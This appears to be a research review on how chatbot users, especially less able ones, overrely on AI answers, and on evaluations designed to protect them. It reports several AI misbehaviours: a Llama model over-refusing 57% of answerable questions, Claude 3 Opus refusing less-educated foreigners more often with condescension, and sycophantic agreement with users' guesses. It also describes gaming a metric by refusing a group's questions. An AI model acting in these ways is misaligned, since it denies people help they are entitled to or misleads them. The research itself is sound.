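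A refusal removes the wrong answer, which lowers *e* even for people who would have believed it, but people dislike refusals more than errors. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with a mix of right answers, wrong answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale, giving bare refusals about 1.2 and wrong answers about 3, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate than the right ones. Giving a reason raised the score for refusals to 1.9 when participants saw two refusals, but made no reliable difference when they saw four. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would teach it to guess instead of refusing.

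Participants who most disliked uncertainty were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they gave lower ratings to chatbots that refused. So some of the people refusals would protect may be the first to switch to a chatbot that never refuses.

Chatbots can also refuse too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. A needless refusal does more harm to people who have no doctor to call, because the chatbot's answer may be the only one available to them. Developers would also have to make sure that refusals don't depend on who is asking, since Claude 3 Opus refused to answer foreigners with less education more often, sometimes with condescension.

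### Showing sources

Sources seem to help more than explanations. In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Si (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that adding a model's explanations to search results was no better than showing the search results alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people judged more answers correct when they saw a model's reasoning, even though they were paid 25 cents for each accurate judgement.

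A source, however, helps only if the reader opens it, understands it and judges whether it supports the answer. Even physicians working in dermatology often failed to judge this correctly, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust when their support is weak. A link to English Wikipedia is no use to someone who reads only Hindi. Sources therefore probably give the most help to people who could already check answers fairly well. A chatbot could narrow the gap by quoting the one sentence that settles the question, with its date, from a page in the user's language. If no such page exists, the chatbot could translate a quotation, but the user couldn't verify the translation.

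### Asking for the user's answer first

Some designs make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* says they may reduce overreliance but take effort from users. The mole and rash experiments gave suggestive but weak evidence about the effect of whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer.

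Writing down an answer before seeing the chatbot's helps people who already have some idea of the answer. A nurse who has written down a dose will notice when the chatbot gives a different one. A father who has no idea of the dose can only write down a guess, and he has little reason to prefer it to the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot can read his guess, it may also agree with him out of sycophancy. A sensible design would therefore hide the user's answer from the model.

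### Combining independent answers

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and the person never sees the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers simulated this with over 41,000 existing judgements on ten sets of yes-or-no tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The method was right 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. The weakest third of participants gained 8 points and the strongest third 1.9. The table shows how often each approach reached the right answer when the first person and the AI disagreed.

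| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decides independently | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their own answers, which protected them from the AI's errors but made them miss more of its correct answers. With the new method, people accept more of the AI's errors. Accuracy was about 12 points lower than with advice when the AI was wrong and about 10 points higher when it was right. The method therefore beats advice if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these tasks it was right 77% of the time. The method can make weaker performers more accurate, but it does not reduce the number of AI errors they accept.

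The gain depends heavily on how well the second person performs. Weak performers gained 17 points compared with receiving advice when a strong performer broke the ties, but lost 1 point when another weak performer did. People with few other sources rarely have a strong performer to call on. The method also did worse than some forms of AI advice at spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where people alone were right only 51% of the time.

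A health service could have a patient and a chatbot each judge how urgent the symptoms are, and have a nurse decide when they disagree. Berger and colleagues needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so this would be expensive, though cheaper than having the nurse see everyone. It would also miss cases where the patient and the chatbot both wrongly choose to wait. These could be common, because people in the medical scenarios tended to underestimate urgency.

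Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used advice. That counts against the idea that weaker performers are generally more credulous, at least on tasks like these.

### Teaching people where a model fails

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to make users better at predicting an LLM's mistakes. Twenty people said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen people improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

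People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and those with it by 11. This is encouraging, but the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried using online workers, but many misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons, so the people who most needed the lesson may have been the hardest to teach. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

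The lesson made people worse at predicting failures in four subjects. Their accuracy fell by 10 points in anatomy and by 52 in moral scenarios. They seem to have applied warnings to questions the warnings did not cover.

As models improve, there may be fewer patterns of error to teach users. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 often failed on five types of problem, which together accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o often failed on only one type, which accounted for 11% of its errors. Learning to avoid that type would not help a user with the other 89%.

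Users who know when to avoid a chatbot may still not know what to do instead. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same kind of lesson and found that people with an LLM's help did not answer more questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to help users who realise they should not rely on the model but can't do the task themselves.

### Trials of AI literacy lessons

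Other lessons teach people about chatbots in general. Many trials measure only knowledge or attitudes, and improving those may not change what people do. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing lesson in a trial with 274 people. The lesson raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but trust in AI fell about as much in the control group as in the group that took the lesson.

Three trials measured something closer to behaviour:

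- Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read a text about ChatGPT's workings and limits or a short introduction. The students then solved eight puzzles with its advice, half of which was wrong.
- Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave some French school classes a two-hour workshop. Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot for science problems, with suggested prompts that were either good or missing key information.
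- Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested an animation and a set of images with 592 Australian adults who had not been to university. They then asked how likely people were to put various health questions to ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trial | What the lesson should reduce | With lesson | Without | What it should leave alone | With lesson | Without |
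|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Wrong advice followed | 48.7% | 55.9% | Correct advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Clerc and colleagues | Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% | Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Ayre and colleagues (animation) | Intention to ask risky questions | 2.42 | 3.12 | Intention to ask safer questions | 3.94 | 3.89 |

The Estonian result is the most worrying. The fall in how often students followed wrong advice could be chance, but the rise in how often they rejected correct advice probably was not (p = 0.025). If both figures are right and a chatbot is correct 90% of the time, the lesson would lead a student to reject 16 more correct answers out of every 100 answers and avoid less than one wrong one. The lesson would prevent more mistakes than it caused only if the chatbot was wrong more than 71% of the time. These figures are very rough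 because they come from 36 students, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier trials in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice.

Teaching general suspicion of AI seems to be a mistake. TRR 318, a German research programme, reports that when two of its members, Peters and Scharlau, urged people to be sceptical of an AI's advice about images, performance tended to get worse. The French workshop had pupils practise judging particular prompts and answers. Afterwards, they asked follow-up questions after 59% of their poor prompts, against 28% in the control group, and judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But the researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

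The Australian lesson targeted people with less education and discouraged only the riskier questions, such as whether symptoms justify seeing a doctor. That reduces *N* where *L* is high, without requiring anyone to spot an error. The effect on those questions did not clearly differ by health literacy, but only 17% of participants had limited health literacy, and people may not do what they say they intend to. People who can't see a doctor may end up asking no one if they stop asking ChatGPT.

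None of these trials shows that literacy lessons help the least able people most. Clerc and colleagues did not collect the data needed to compare groups. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* lists distrust and unequal benefit among the possible harms of teaching people to think critically about health.

Professionals trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that compared physicians who received some wrong recommendations with others who received only correct ones. According to *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a 2026 talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. All the physicians had trained in AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have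 done worse without that training.

### Better measures of overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to stop measuring overreliance as a single yes-or-no decision. For example, when someone writes a letter with a chatbot, researchers could measure how much of the chatbot's text remains in the final version and whether an early suggestion still shapes the letter many messages later.

They also want researchers to look at outcomes, weeks later if necessary. By their definition, people overrely on a chatbot when they follow its advice and don't achieve what they wanted. This would include accurate but unsuitable advice, such as a recommendation to cut prices that ruins a shop with thin margins. It would also count bad luck as overreliance, because a tenant can follow sound advice and still lose her case.

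Finally, they propose recording behaviour such as clicking on sources and asking follow-up questions, and planting errors in controlled studies to see whether people rely less on wrong answers. All these measures would be useful, but researchers will learn who is worst off only if they also compare groups of users.

### An evaluation by user group

A test of whether AI errors harm the least able most could work like this:

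1. Researchers choose questions that people really ask, for instance about medicines or tenancy, and experts agree on the right answers.
2. They recruit people who differ in knowledge of the subject, command of the language and access to other sources. They measure each of these directly, because having a degree says little about whether someone knows tenancy law.
3. Participants answer each question alone and may say "I don't know".
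4. They then see a chatbot's answer. Every question has a right and a wrong version, and chance decides which one a person sees. The wrong versions copy real mistakes, including omissions.
5. Participants check the answer however they would at home, then give a final answer and say what they would do next.
6. For each group, researchers calculate adoption of correct advice, resistance to wrong advice, and the share of all wrong answers followed. The last figure includes people who had no answer to begin with.
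7. Other members of the same groups question the real chatbot in their own words, and experts grade its replies. This shows whether some groups get more wrong answers.
8. Researchers publish the worst-off group's results beside the average.

The choice of measure matters because a person can score well on some measures while accepting every wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* uses "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, someone who believes everything it says has a false trust of only 5%.

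If researchers plant errors at a realistic rate of 1 in 20, someone who answers 20 questions would meet only one. Planting five yields more data but may make people warier than they are at home.

### A better average and a worse result for the smallest group

Suppose a developer uses this evaluation to compare an old model with a new one. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, and people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the share of questions they get right in the end is

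*hq + h(1 − q)R + (1 − h)qA*

where *h* is how often they are right alone, *q* how often the AI is right, *R* their resistance to wrong advice and *A* their adoption of correct advice. (Berger and colleagues use the same formula for people who receive advice.) All the numbers in the table are invented, and arrows show the change from the old model to the new one.

| Group and share of users | Right alone | AI right | Adoption | Resistance | Right in the end |
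|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the subject (70%) | 80% | 85 → 93% | 60 → 70% | 70 → 70% | 86.6 → 91.3% |
| Lay users with other sources (25%) | 60% | 85 → 93% | 60 → 70% | 60 → 50% | 76.8 → 83.9% |
| Lay users with a less common language and nobody to ask (5%) | 50% | 75 → 70% | 60 → 70% | 60 → 30% | 67.5 → 64.0% |
| All users | | | | | 83.2 → 88.1% |

The new model writes the less common language more smoothly but makes slightly more mistakes in it. Its speakers adopt more correct advice, but they also give up many more right answers when the model is wrong. Their result falls by 3.5 points, even though the overall average rises by 4.9. If the developer had left them out of the test, the average would have risen by 5.4 points and their decline would have gone unnoticed.

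The developer could keep the old model for that language until the new one improves. It would not have to cancel the release, which benefits 95% of users.

### Sample size and cost

Researchers should recruit a similar number of people from every group and weight the results by each group's real size when they calculate the average. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 50 people from the smallest group. If each person answers 20 questions and their answers are weakly correlated with one another (0.1), the study would need about 420 people from that group for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 67.5% to 64%. The fall in resistance is much larger, so about 20 people per model would be enough to detect it if a quarter of the answers are wrong.

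Looking for the worst-off group can also produce false alarms. If eight groups' true performance is the same and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest score will typically be about 4 points below the true figure by chance. Researchers can guard against this by naming the groups in advance and retesting whichever scores lowest.

Nahar and colleagues paid each participant $2.94. At that rate, 840 people would cost about $2,500. But most survey panels lack people who struggle with the language or rarely go online. If finding them and hiring interpreters raised the cost to $50 a person, testing 840 people from one such group would cost $42,000. A large AI company could easily afford that before a major release, but many university teams could not.

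### Exposing people to errors

Planting errors in an evaluation means telling participants false things, and those least able to check may go on believing them. Puppart and Aru hid the purpose of their study from the students and explained it afterwards. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants who had made errors learned the correct answers at the end. A written correction may not be enough for someone who reads slowly or leaves early.

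Researchers could correct errors aloud, in the participant's language, and then ask the question again to make sure the participant no longer believes the false answer. They could use stories about invented people and leave out errors that would be dangerous to remember, such as advice to stop tuberculosis treatment after two months. Warning people beforehand that some answers will be wrong is more honest, but it probably makes them more careful, so the results would understate how often they follow errors at home.

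Excluding vulnerable people from a study would protect them from errors in the study, but they would still meet similar errors in ordinary chatbot use, where nobody would correct the errors afterwards.

### Does the label invite condescension?

Some people will object to being called vulnerable, and a company that labels its users this way might start talking down to them. The evaluation doesn't require the chatbot to know who is in which group. The groups depend on the question, so a surgeon could be in the least knowledgeable group for some questions. Ayre and colleagues designed their lesson and its test with six members of the public, and people from these groups could similarly help choose the evaluation's questions and name the groups.

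The objection is stronger once a company has seen the results. If it learns that Zulu speakers follow more wrong answers about medicines, the cheapest response may be to refuse their questions. The group would then score very well on resisting wrong advice, because the chatbot would give them hardly any. Researchers can prevent this by counting a needless refusal as a failure to give correct advice, so that the group's score falls when the chatbot stops answering.
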